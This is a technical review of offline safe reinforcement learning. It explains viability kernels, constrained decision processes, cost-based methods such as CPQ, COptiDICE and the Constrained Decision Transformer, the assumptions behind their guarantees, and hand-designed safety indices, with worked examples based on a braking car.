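# Sources of safety information in offline safe reinforcement learning

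## What an offline learner must know about safety

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed log of past behaviour, with the aim that the controller will avoid harm when it runs. The log may contain years of driving, a hospital's treatment histories or the movements of a factory robot. Training from a log avoids the crashes and overdoses that trial and error could cause. But a log of positions, speeds and commands has no labels for harm unless someone adds them. Every method therefore needs a source of safety information, and that source determines what the designer must supply beforehand and how much anyone can guarantee about the result.

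### Reinforcement learning from a fixed log

Reinforcement learning finds good sequences of decisions by scoring them. At each step, the system is in a state s (for a car, its speed and distance from an obstacle), the controller picks an action a, the system moves to a next state s′, and a reward function assigns the step a number r. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards over a run, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Many algorithms use value functions. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the controller takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards, and V(s) is the expected return from s if the first action also comes from the policy.

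Ordinarily the algorithm tries a policy, records what happens, improves the policy and tries again. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline problem by removing this loop. The algorithm receives an offline dataset, a static set of transitions D = {(s, a, s′, r)}, and has to find the best policy it can with no further contact with the system until deployment. The behaviour policy, π_β, is whatever controller or people chose the actions in D, and the engineer often does not know it. In health care, one of their examples, clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient and would not allow a partly trained one, so records of what physicians did may be the only data available.

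### Distribution shift

The simplest way to use a log is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the logged action in each logged state. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objection, that a clone often cannot surpass the behaviour policy π_β that produced the log. This is a problem when the people in the log were not experts. A better policy has to act differently, so it will also reach different states. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that a policy that improves on π_β cannot visit the same states equally often. The mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the controller meets in use is called distribution shift. Designers can limit it by keeping the new policy close to the old one, but this also limits how much it can improve.

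One of the two causes of this damage is error in the value function. A standard update moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum covers all actions a′, including those the log never shows in s′. A neural network has to extrapolate the values of these unseen actions. Some of its estimates are too high, and the maximum favours them. An online controller would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate. Offline, the error remains, and further updates spread it to earlier states. According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, policies trained naively in this way can fail catastrophically because the bad estimates lead them outside the dataset.

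The other route needs no value function. Levine and colleagues consider a favorable case in which every logged state comes with the optimal action, and a policy learns to copy it with error rate ε on states like those in the log. Over a run of H steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes is C + H²ε, where C is a constant. If the learner can instead collect new states by running its own policy, and is given the optimal action for each, the bound falls to C + Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the second term is 10 mistakes in the first bound and 0.1 in the second. The first bound grows with H² because one mistake can put the system in an unfamiliar state, where ε no longer applies, and the policy may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same compounding of errors.

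Distribution shift matters more for safety than for reward, because overrating a reward lowers performance somewhat, whereas underrating a danger can steer the system into it. Besides a better policy, a safety filter (a run-time component that replaces a proposed action with a nearby one judged safe) can cause the shift. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, point out that such a filter alters the system's behaviour and so shifts the distribution away from the one it was trained on. The environment can also change while the policy stays the same. Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, mainly address this case, where the deployment environment differs from the one behind the log in ways that nobody predicted.

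### Safe now, and safe from now on

Even with perfect data, the designer would have to define a safe state. The obvious definition, a state in which nothing is wrong, is too weak.

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall. It must stay at least 2 m away and can brake at 5 m/s². Its state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards it. The constraint set is the set of states that do not violate the requirement now, which here means all states with d ≥ 2, at any speed. In general, the designer defines one or more functions of the state, each non-negative where its requirement holds, and the constraint set contains the states where all of them are non-negative. For the car, the function is d − 2. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 m apart, where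 the function is their separation in metres minus 30.

At 30 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car is still 28 m short of the 2 m line, so it violates nothing. But stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, or 40 m at 20 m/s. Even if the car brakes fully now, it crosses the 2 m line at about 11 m/s and hits the wall at 10 m/s. Situations like this, where no action can prevent a future collision, are known as inevitable collision states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses this term and notes that they also arise in narrow passages and near moving obstacles, where they are much harder to spot by eye.

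The designer wants an invariant safe set, which is a subset of the constraint set that the system can stay in forever if it starts there and takes suitable actions. For a system that moves in discrete steps, it is enough to check that every state in the set has an action whose next state is also in the set, because the same condition then holds at each later step.

The car has many invariant safe sets. The parked cars form one (v = 0, d ≥ 2), since a car with its brakes on stays where it is. A roomier one is d ≥ 2 + v²/5, the set that a driver can hold without ever braking harder than 2.5 m/s²; at 20 m/s it begins at 82 m. The largest of them all is the viability kernel, and for this car it is

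d ≥ 2 + v²/10.

At 20 m/s the kernel's edge lies at 42 m. A car there can just avoid a violation by braking with full force at once and stopping on the 2 m line, but a car one metre closer cannot stop in time. Derajić and Hobbs et al. both derive this kernel by hand for a braking vehicle, with the same parabola as its edge. The term comes from Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies that theory to harvested ecosystems, describes the kernel as the union of all invariant safe sets. Combining two such sets gives another invariant safe set, because each state can keep using the actions that kept it safe before. So any invariant safe set, however cautious, lies inside the kernel, and the kernel lies inside the constraint set.

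The minimum safe distance must depend on speed, so a wider fixed margin is not enough. If the designer replaced d ≥ 2 with d ≥ 42, the rule would be too lax for a car at 30 m/s, which needs 92 m, and far too strict for one at 1 m/s, which needs 2.1 m. It would not be invariant either, because any car that reaches the 42 m line while still moving forward crosses it the next instant.

There is also a delay between leaving the kernel and the first violation. A car that holds 20 m/s leaves the kernel at 42 m and commits its first violation two seconds later, at 2 m. A log with ten records a second would contain about twenty records from that interval, none showing a violation, although one was already unavoidable. A method that starts from recorded violations has to work back across those two seconds.

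Planning ahead helps only if the plan extends far enough. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulate an emergency-braking task with a controller that plans five steps ahead, carries out the first, and plans again. They placed no condition on the state in which each plan ended. By the fourth step, the car was braking as hard as it could and a violation was already unavoidable. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that a rule to avoid failure at every step may eventually become impossible to obey.

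The kernel describes what some policy could achieve, and a particular policy may achieve far less. At 50 m and 20 m/s the car is inside the kernel, but a policy that never brakes will still drive it into the wall. Yang and colleagues therefore define a separate safe region for each policy. In their braking task, that region grew with training. A policy trained for 50 steps eventually left the constraint set, while after 10,000 steps the trajectory they show stayed inside. Early in training, a policy may therefore be unable to recover from a state that a better policy could recover from.

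The kernel also depends on how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where it can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the edge at 20 m/s moves from 42 m to 82 m, and a controller built for the dry road would start braking 40 m too late. Engineers can allow for this by using the robust version of the kernel that Derajić defines, which requires a safe course of action against every disturbance within stated bounds. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model stops holding once the real system differs significantly from the model.

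With more than a few state variables, designers usually have to replace the formula with a numerical approximation. The common algorithms divide the state space into a grid, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that at any finite resolution the result may count unsafe states as safe. An offline learner often faces a harder problem, because it lacks the equations of motion and has only the transitions in D. If every driver in the log began to brake at 80 m, D contains no car at 45 m and 20 m/s. That state is in the kernel, but the data alone are not enough to show it. The designer has to add some physics, trust the network's extrapolation, or treat the state as unsafe for lack of evidence.

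### Three meanings of "specifying a safe set"

Researchers in this field often state whether a method requires a specified safe set, but the phrase can refer to quite different demands on the designer.

The least demanding way to provide safety information is to name the states that violate the safety requirement. For the car, this means writing d < 2 or marking the logged states where it happened. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this as one of seven common ways to state a safety requirement. It requires knowing what counts as harm, but not how the system moves.

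Supplying an invariant safe set takes much more work than naming violations. A designer who provides d ≥ 2 + v²/10 has already calculated the braking distance, and a safety filter can use the formula directly. In principle, the named violations and the dynamics together determine the kernel, so the designer makes no new judgement about harm but does have to do the calculation, which is the hard part for most real systems.

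Each transition carries a cost c, and the designer must separately set a budget, the largest total cost per episode they will accept. If every tenth of a second inside the 2 m line costs 1, a budget of 10 allows one second there per episode. In the most popular formulation that Wachi and colleagues describe, the limit applies to the expected total, so a budget of 1 would allow a policy with no violations in nineteen episodes out of twenty and twenty violating steps in the other. They also list stricter formulations, which require either the total cost or the cost of each step to stay within the limit with probability 1.

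A small budget also limits the risk in individual runs. The probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violating steps, so an expected count of 0.05 caps the chance of a violation at 5%. Because costs are never negative, a budget of zero on the expected total means that a run has probability zero of containing a violation. For the car, a policy can meet that requirement only if it starts inside the viability kernel. No policy can meet it from 30 m at 20 m/s, however well trained.

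A method may need one of these and not the others. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify violations from the costs in the log, fix the budget at zero and learn the invariant set from the data. Tabbara and Sibai also learn the invariant set, but from states labelled safe or unsafe, and they set no budget. They contrast their hard requirement with the soft one of keeping average cost below a threshold. Han and colleagues include a budget in their problem statement but judge the safety of a planned course by how densely the data cover it. So a method said to "need no safe set" may work without being given the invariant set but still need data that identify violations. These two kinds of information take very different amounts of effort to provide.

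Safety information can come from several sources. Someone can attach a cost label to every logged transition. An engineer can design a function of the state by hand that is low where the system is safe and rises towards danger. The learner can use states that someone has labelled to infer from which other states the system can stay safe. People can judge stretches of behaviour without scoring each step. If none of these is available, the learner can rely on the distribution of the data, assuming that past operators mostly stayed in safe states.

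## Starting from a cost label on every transition

Most research on offline safe reinforcement learning assumes that the log has a cost label c on every transition. The label can mark a violation, as for the car inside the 2 m line, or measure something that should stay low. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) uses the torque that the controller applies at each step as the cost, with the aim of prolonging the life of robot motors. This approach doesn't require a safe set, but someone has to write the cost function and evaluate it on every transition, and the labels don't train the learner to avoid harms that the function leaves out.

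### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It takes the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a cost function and a budget κ. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

where τ is an episode that π generates, R(τ) is its total reward and C(τ) is its total cost. Both expectations concern episodes of the new policy, and the log contains none of those.

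Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the plain sum of costs over an episode, whereas Xu and colleagues discount later costs by a factor of γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start, so a budget of 20 restricts late violations much less than it would under the plain sum.

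A limit on average cost permits rare severe episodes. A policy that costs 0 in nine of ten episodes and 200 in the other averages 20, so it meets a budget of 20 just as a policy that costs 20 every time does. For the car, that can mean twenty seconds inside the 2 m line on one run in ten instead of two seconds on every run. If costs are non-negative and average 20, Markov's inequality implies that at most 10% of episodes can cost 200 or more, and at most 1% can cost 2,000 or more.

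A designer who cannot accept this needs a different constraint. Wachi and colleagues describe a joint chance constraint, which caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. A cap of 5% would rule out the policy with one bad episode in ten. They add that this constraint is hard to solve directly, so most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. A state-wise constraint, the per-step limit mentioned earlier, is stricter still. Xu and colleagues call state-wise constraints hard and expected ones soft, and they use the soft kind, as do most of the methods below.

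Algorithms commonly handle the budget with a weight λ ≥ 0 on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier. They train the policy to maximise expected reward minus λ times expected cost, raising λ while the policy is over budget and lowering it while the policy is under. An offline learner can't run the policy to measure its cost, as an online learner can, so it has to estimate the cost from data. Liu and colleagues point out that errors in this estimate are more serious than errors in estimated reward. If every reward estimate is 5 too high, the best policy still ranks highest. But the learner compares the cost estimate with a fixed budget, so if the budget is 20, a policy with a true cost of 24 and an estimated cost of 19 passes, and λ falls when it should rise.

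### Cost critics and reweighted logs

A cost critic Q_c(s, a) estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The learner trains it like a reward critic, with the cost c in place of the reward r. The learner can then combine the two critics with a penalty for straying from the behaviour policy, but Xu and colleagues argue that these demands conflict when the log mixes data from safe and unsafe controllers. The policy has to stray from the logged behaviour to avoid copying unsafe actions. Deleting the unsafe controller's data removes the conflict, but also removes high-reward transitions that the learner could have combined with safe ones.

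Their own algorithm, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe. It first fits a conditional variational autoencoder to the log. This network encodes each action, given its state, as a distribution over short codes and then reconstructs the action. For typical logged actions, that distribution stays close to a standard normal, so CPQ counts an action as unfamiliar if its distribution is further away than a threshold d. Training then repeats three updates:

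1. The cost critic fits the logged costs, while an extra term pushes up Q_c for unfamiliar actions until it exceeds the budget l. Xu and colleagues aim for 1.5 times the budget.
2. The reward critic moves towards r + γ·1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l]·Q_r(s′, a′). The bracket equals 1 if the next action looks affordable and 0 otherwise, so reward that lies beyond an unaffordable action counts for nothing.
3. The policy maximises 1[Q_c(s, a) ≤ l]·Q_r(s, a).

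Zero works as a penalty because rewards in this set-up are never negative. If rewards could be negative, zero could be better than some of them, and the engineer would have to shift the reward scale first.

They tested CPQ on three simulated walking and running robots, with logs of two million transitions, half from a safe controller and half from an unsafe one that earned more reward. CPQ earned more reward than the adapted offline methods and kept within the cost limit. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the autoencoder had mistakenly flagged familiar actions. CPQ has done less well on other tasks. In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), it earned almost no reward in simulated driving, and its cost on a set of robot tasks averaged about three and a half times the limit.

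*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) instead optimises a distribution d(s, a), the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Expected reward and expected cost are both averages over d, so the constrained problem becomes a linear program in d. A further constraint makes the time spent in each state match the time that the starting states and the dynamics send there. Without it, the program could put all its weight on a high-reward, low-cost state even if no policy could spend all its time there. *COptiDICE* also subtracts a penalty for the distance between d and the distribution of the logged data.

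The learner cannot sample from d, but it can reweight the log. Suppose that 60% of logged steps come from fast driving, with an average cost of 0.3 per step, and 40% from slow driving at no cost. The average cost over the log is then 0.18 per step. Weighting the fast steps by 0.5 and the slow ones by 1.75 changes their shares to 30% and 70% and lowers the average cost to 0.09, which is within a limit of 0.1. For given values of λ and of a value function, COptiDICE computes the best weights with a closed-form formula that favours steps where reward minus λ times cost is high. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later paper in the same line, notes that the designer still has to extract a policy that reproduces the weighted distribution, and gives the full derivation.

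The 0.09 is an estimate from a finite log, and Lee and colleagues found that constraining the plain estimate could lead to severe violations when the policy ran. COptiDICE therefore finds the small distortion of the log that most raises the policy's estimated cost, and requires that higher cost to stay within the limit. If the distortion raised 0.09 to 0.11, the car would have to slow down further. The permitted size of the distortion is ε. An earlier estimator, CoinDICE, gives an asymptotic confidence bound when ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N, for N logged samples. COptiDICE solves only the inner part of CoinDICE's problem, with the weights held fixed, and leaves ε for the designer to tune.

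### Cost targets and filtered episodes

Liu and colleagues avoid constrained optimisation. Their Constrained Decision Transformer is a sequence model, the kind of network that underlies language models. It learns to predict each logged action from recent states and actions, the total reward remaining in the logged episode, and the total cost remaining, called the cost-to-go. At run time, the operator enters a desired return and the budget as the starting values. After each step, the controller subtracts the reward and cost received, so that C_{t+1} = C_t − c_t in the notation of *CORMA* (2026). If a car starts with a budget of 20 and incurs a cost of 3, its cost-to-go becomes 17, and the controller acts like the logged drivers who had a cost of 17 remaining.

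The operator can change the controller's cost budget without retraining, whereas CPQ and COptiDICE fix the budget before training. But the system has to measure its cost while it runs. If reviewers assigned the cost labels by watching recordings afterwards, the controller has no cost to subtract from the budget during operation.

The model imitates episodes that match its targets but does not enforce the budget. Liu and colleagues found that a cost target alone could hardly ensure safety, and they added other changes, including a randomised policy. The operator may also request a combination of return and cost that no logged episode achieved. Koirala and colleagues saw frequent violations in their tests, especially with small budgets.

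BC-Safe is the simplest method. It keeps only the logged episodes with C(τ) ≤ κ and trains a clone on them. If nine episodes have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 200, the average meets a budget of 20, but the filter still removes the severe episode. However, the filter applies only to the log, and the clone's mistakes can still compound and lead it into states from which no safe episode shows a way back. The filter also keeps episodes in which a reckless driver was lucky. Koirala and colleagues add that BC-Safe needs enough safe episodes and has to be retrained for each new budget. It also ignores rewards, so it cannot prefer the better of two safe drivers.

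### More recent methods

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) traces another weakness of the Constrained Decision Transformer to its treatment of cost as a target. A budget of 20 is an upper limit, so an episode that costs 5 is acceptable, but a model given 20 draws mainly on logged episodes that cost about 20. Those episodes may be few, and they are the closest to violating the limit.

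Su and colleagues apply the same filter as BC-Safe, then add a constant offset, κ − C(τ), to the cost-to-go of each remaining episode. With a budget of 20, an episode with a total cost of 5 gets an offset of 15. Its cost-to-go starts at 20 instead of 5, and after it incurs a cost of 3, its cost-to-go is 17 instead of 2. The states and actions don't change. The model learns to associate a starting value of 20 with every safe episode, and the operator can still use the reward target to request a high-reward one. In a simplified driving task with a penalty above a speed of 10, a model trained only on episodes at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit, while a model trained on relabelled episodes kept a margin below it. Su and colleagues report costs within budget on 35 of 38 benchmark tasks. The filter and the offset both depend on κ, so a new budget means preparing the data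 and training again.

In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) also use the unsafe episodes. They sort the log into a desirable set of safe episodes with high reward and an undesirable set of unsafe episodes and safe ones with low reward. They then train a classifier to distinguish the two sets and use its scores to steer the policy towards the desirable set and away from the undesirable one. This avoids training the policy while the penalty weight λ changes, which can make training unstable. The method resembles learning from human feedback, but it sorts episodes by their recorded costs and rewards instead of by human judgements.

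In Latent Safety-Prioritized Constraints (LSPC), Koirala and colleagues return to critics but evaluate only logged actions. They fit the cost critic by expectile regression, which here penalises overestimates of a state's cost more than underestimates, so the estimate leans towards the lower-cost logged actions. They then train an autoencoder on the log, weighting each action by exp(λ(V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a))), where λ is now a fixed setting. With their λ of 2, an action whose cost is one unit below the state's value gets a weight of about 7.4, and one whose cost is one unit above it gets 0.14. Codes near zero therefore decode into typical, low-cost actions. A second network picks the code with the highest expected reward within a narrow band around zero.

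LSPC's training does not use the budget. The width of the band determines how cautious the policy is. It was ±0.25 in most of the experiments and ±0.6 on most tasks of one benchmark suite, where costs were low enough to leave room for more reward. A designer with a required budget has to find a suitable width by testing, and every test on the real system carries the risk that offline training was meant to avoid.

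*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to stay close to the log and how to handle conflicts between reward and cost. Its method, DRCORL, models the behaviour policy with a diffusion model, which generates each action by removing noise from a random starting point over at least ten steps. Because this is slow, the diffusion model is used only in training, to penalise a simpler, faster policy for straying from the behaviour policy. At each update, the learner compares the direction that improves the reward objective with the one that improves the cost objective. If the angle between them is below 90°, it averages them. Otherwise, it removes from each the part that works against the other before averaging. Two margins around the budget control when the learner switches between pursuing reward, reducing cost and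 combining the two.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the two families in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They add learned reward and cost critics to the training of a sequence model, so that it favours actions with high return and low violation. They report that the policy still adapts to new budgets without retraining. Their analysis covers nearly deterministic systems, which favour models that imitate past outcomes because chance has little effect on those outcomes.

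### What the guarantees assume

Several of these papers prove bounds, and all the bounds concern expected cost. None of them excludes the single episode at 200.

For CPQ, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimated cost at logged states ends up within the budget, and that the reward falls short of the best safe policy by at most

4γ/(1 − γ)³ · G · √δ,

where δ bounds the critics' fitting error. G contains a term that grows as the log's coverage gets thinner: it depends on the lowest frequency with which the behaviour policy visits any state that the learned policy visits. If the new policy relies on a state that the log almost never contains, the bound becomes useless. The first factor is already about four million at γ = 0.99.

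Koirala and colleagues bound the violation itself. If c never exceeds C_m, the expected discounted cost exceeds the budget by at most

2C_m/(1 − γ)² · (√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2)).

Here ε₁ is an assumed limit on the divergence between the learned policy and the autoencoder's safe policy, and ε₂ is an assumed limit on the divergence between that safe policy and the optimal one. With C_m = 1, γ = 0.99 (the paper's setting) and a small divergence of 0.02 for each, the bound is 20,000 × 0.2 = 4,000, although the discounted cost of an episode can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. To guarantee an excess of at most 1, both divergences would have to be around one billionth. The theorem shows what the violation depends on, but an engineer cannot use it to certify a controller.

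They also estimate how much data the method needs. To bring the violation below χ, the log must grow in proportion to 1/χ⁴, so halving the violation takes sixteen times as much data. They require only that the log contains some safe samples and that a technical condition on the policy class holds. However, one step of the proof replaces the policy's average error over the states that the optimal policy visits with its average error over the logged states. The stated reason is that the ratio of the two densities averages 1, which does not justify this step. Suppose that hard braking makes up 1% of the log but half of the optimal policy's time, and that the learned policy is completely wrong there and right everywhere else. Its average error is then 0.01 over the log but 0.5 over the states that the optimal policy visits. The result therefore also needs a coverage assumption, that errors do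 not concentrate in states that are rare in the log.

Guo and colleagues bound the new policy's expected cost by that of the behaviour policy plus a term that grows with the divergence between the two policies and again contains 1/(1 − γ)². If the people in the log averaged a cost of 50 and the budget is 20, the bound guarantees only that a perfect copy of them would cost no more than 50. A second theorem gives a log size sufficient for coming close to the budget, but it covers finite sets of states and actions, and its proof leaves out the diffusion penalty for simplicity.

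### Checks on the log

Before choosing among these methods, a designer can learn a good deal from the log itself.

Which methods can use the cost labels depends on whether the labels belong to steps or to whole episodes. CPQ, COptiDICE, LSPC and DRCORL all read a cost from each transition, and the sequence models need the remaining cost at every step. If an inspector recorded only a total cost of 200 for a trip, BC-Safe can still filter the trip, and the sorting step of trajectory classification can also work from totals. Spreading the 200 evenly over 1,000 steps would produce step labels, but it would assign the same cost to driving out of the garage as to the moment before the crash.

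The designer should also count the violations, because a log without any may be harder to learn from than one with many. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, removed all unsafe data from the logs of 17 simulated robot tasks and retrained existing methods. LSPC stayed within the cost limit on two tasks and the Constrained Decision Transformer on one. Plain cloning and FISOR, a method that learns which states can be kept safe, exceeded the limit on every task. The paper gives the example of an operator who stops a robot just before each collision. The log then ends in states outside the viability kernel, all labelled 0, and the learner has no evidence that they are dangerous.

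The proposed solution adds safety information from other sources. A large language model writes a deliberately strict cost function from a verbal description of the constraint, and the designers check it against at most 100 unsafe transitions. A learned model of the dynamics then simulates where logged states could lead. With these additions, FISOR met the limit on 15 of the 17 tasks and LSPC met it on 8. However, FISOR's average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

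If no episode in the log stays within the budget, BC-Safe and the relabelling method of Su and colleagues have nothing left to train on. A method with critics could in principle still join the safe first half of one episode to the safe second half of another, if the two episodes pass through similar states.

When a dataset has some episodes within the cost budget and others at or over it, Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the best reward in each group. If the best reward is 300 within the budget and 450 at or over it, the most rewarding behaviour in the log is unsafe, and a learner that maximises reward will tend towards it. If the figures are reversed, an ordinary offline method that ignores cost may already be safe, as Liu and colleagues found in experiments. The comparison is less reliable in very random environments, where one lucky episode can set the best safe reward at a level that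 no policy could repeat.

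## Designing an energy function by hand

An energy function is a formula that measures how close a state is to harm, with low values for safe states and higher values nearer danger. An engineer who knows the system can write one by hand, and it also covers states that no log contains. The controller must keep the value from exceeding a threshold. This source needs no cost labels, so it works even when the operator stopped the robot before every collision and the log contains no violations. But the designer must know a good deal about how the system moves before training starts.

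### The safety index

Hand-designed energy functions are older than deep learning. In 1986, Oussama Khatib described potential fields for robots, in which obstacles push the robot away as if by a physical force. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) places potential fields in the same family as the safe set algorithm, which Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published in 2014. The safe set algorithm's energy function is called a safety index, φ, and its threshold is 0.

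The designer starts from a function φ₀ that is positive where the requirement is violated. For the braking car that has to stay 2 m from a wall, φ₀ = 2 − d. This function ignores speed, so the general form of the index adds rates of change:

φ = φ₀* + k₁φ̇₀ + … + kₙφ₀⁽ⁿ⁾.

Here φ₀* is φ₀ or a reshaped version that is zero in the same places, and the dot means the rate of change over time. The designer keeps adding derivatives until the control directly affects the rate of change of the last one. For the car, the rate of change of 2 − d is the closing speed v, and the brakes change v directly, so one extra term is enough.

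For robots that have to avoid obstacles, Zhao and colleagues use

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ,

where d_min is the smallest permitted distance and ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes (−v for an approaching car). The designer tunes the exponent n, the gain k on speed and the extra margin σ. With n = 1 and σ = 0, the car's index is 2 − d + kv.

At each step, the controller may only take an action whose next state x′ satisfies

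φ(x′) ≤ max(φ(x) − η, 0).

Below the threshold, any action that keeps the index at or below 0 is allowed. Above it, the action must lower the index by at least η or bring it down to 0. A safety filter enforces this rule by choosing the nearest permitted action. The rule is a state-wise constraint, so there is no budget to set.

A state can have a low index and still be unsafe. With k = 1, a car 1 m from the wall and reversing away at 2 m/s has an index of 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, although it is inside the 2 m line. The invariant safe set therefore consists of the states that satisfy both φ ≤ 0 and the original requirement d ≥ 2.

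### Checking the index against the brakes

According to Zhao and colleagues, the 2014 work showed that some action can always stop the index from rising at the threshold if the control input has no limits. Real brakes can't provide unlimited deceleration. The index 2 − d + kv changes at a rate of v plus k times the acceleration, which is v − 5k under full braking at 5 m/s², so the brakes can stop the index from rising only while v ≤ 5k.

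Suppose the designer picks k = 1. A car at 22 m and 20 m/s has an index of 2 − 22 + 20 = 0, so the filter accepts this state. To hold the index there, the car would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times as hard as it can. Even under full braking, the index rises by 12.5 in the first second. The car needs 40 m to stop, so it crosses the 2 m line at about 14 m/s. At 10 m/s or less, a car with an index of 0 can still stop in time, so a designer who tests only at those speeds will not see the fault.

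A larger gain fixes this but makes the index more cautious. For a top speed of 20 m/s, k must be at least 4, which puts the threshold at 82 m at that speed. The index 2 − d + v²/10 does better because it includes the braking distance, v²/10. Under full braking, this term falls exactly as fast as the distance d, so the index stays constant at every speed, and its threshold is the edge of the viability kernel.

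However, full braking can only hold that index constant, not lower it, so a car above the threshold cannot meet a rule with η > 0. Using v²/9 instead lets full braking lower the index slightly and moves the threshold at 20 m/s from 42 m to about 46 m.

Zhao and colleagues give a general condition for the parameters of their index when the controller acts continuously and η = 0:

n(σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min / v_max,

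where v_max is the top speed and a_min is the strongest deceleration, written as a negative number. With n = 1, this reduces to v_max ≤ 5k for the car. With n = 2 and σ = 0, a top speed of 20 m/s requires a gain of about 1,281. The exponent matters a great deal for how early the car has to slow down:

| Index | Threshold at 10 m/s | Threshold at 20 m/s | Speeds at which full braking can hold it |
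|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − d + v | 12 m | 22 m | up to 5 m/s |
| 2 − d + 4v | 42 m | 82 m | up to 20 m/s |
| 4 − d² + 1,281v | 113 m | 160 m | up to 20 m/s |
| 2 − d + v²/10 | 12 m | 42 m | all |

An index that seems sensible can thus be unsafe or needlessly strict, and the designer can tell only by comparing it with the actuator limits over the whole range of speeds. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, simulate the unsafe case, in which a vehicle with a plain distance index brakes too late and hits an obstacle. Zhao and colleagues mapped the permitted actions of a simulated robot in one unsafe state. The plain distance index permitted no actions, while adding the speed term permitted some. A larger k permitted more, but the robot's reward fell as k grew. They conclude that the best k is the smallest one that leaves a permitted action in every state.

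### The implicit safe set algorithm

Finding the nearest permitted action is easy if the engineer has equations of motion that are linear in the action, because the problem is then a small quadratic program. The implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA) of Zhao and colleagues is for systems without such equations. It needs only a black box, such as a simulator, that returns the next state for any state and action. Before operation, the designer chooses the index with a rule like the one above, which uses only the limits on speed and acceleration. During operation, ISSA checks each proposed action by simulating one step and computing the index of the resulting state.

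If an action fails the check, ISSA searches outwards from it in several random directions. It doubles its step until it reaches a permitted action, and then repeatedly halves the interval between the last forbidden action and the first permitted one.

For example, suppose a car is at 82.5 m and 20 m/s, the index is 2 − d + 4v, and the control step is 0.1 s. The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², which would raise the index from −0.5 to 2.3. The search lowers the acceleration by 1 m/s², then doubles the step each time, trying 1, −1 and −5 m/s². Only the last passes. Repeatedly halving the interval between −1 and −5 then gives about −3.7 m/s², the gentlest braking that keeps the index from rising above 0.

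With many action dimensions, all the random directions can miss the permitted region. If they do, ISSA tests a grid of actions, refining it until one passes, then searches along the line between that action and the proposed one. Zhao and colleagues prove that this takes finitely many steps whenever the permitted region contains a small cube of actions. With ten search directions, simulator queries took almost 99% of the computing time. Using three directions instead reduced the computing time to 30% and the reward to 74% of their previous levels. The reward fell because the filter found permitted actions further from the proposed ones.

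Their first theorem concerns forward invariance: a system that starts in the invariant set never leaves it. It rests on these assumptions:

- The robot moves in a plane, and circles represent the robot and the obstacles.
- The state and the action fully determine the next state.
- Speed, relative acceleration and relative turning rate have known bounds, and the last two can be zero.
- Some action produces any combination of acceleration and turning rate within those bounds, in every state.
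- At most one obstacle at a time is close enough for its index to reach the threshold.
- The time between control steps is negligible.
- The algorithm can query the true dynamics, or a simulator that matches them.

Zhao and colleagues say their assumptions about motion, timing and obstacles are easy to meet in practice, which seems optimistic for a road vehicle. Tyres share their grip between braking and turning, so a car in a hard bend cannot also brake at 5 m/s². In dense traffic, braking lowers the index for the car in front but raises it for the car behind.

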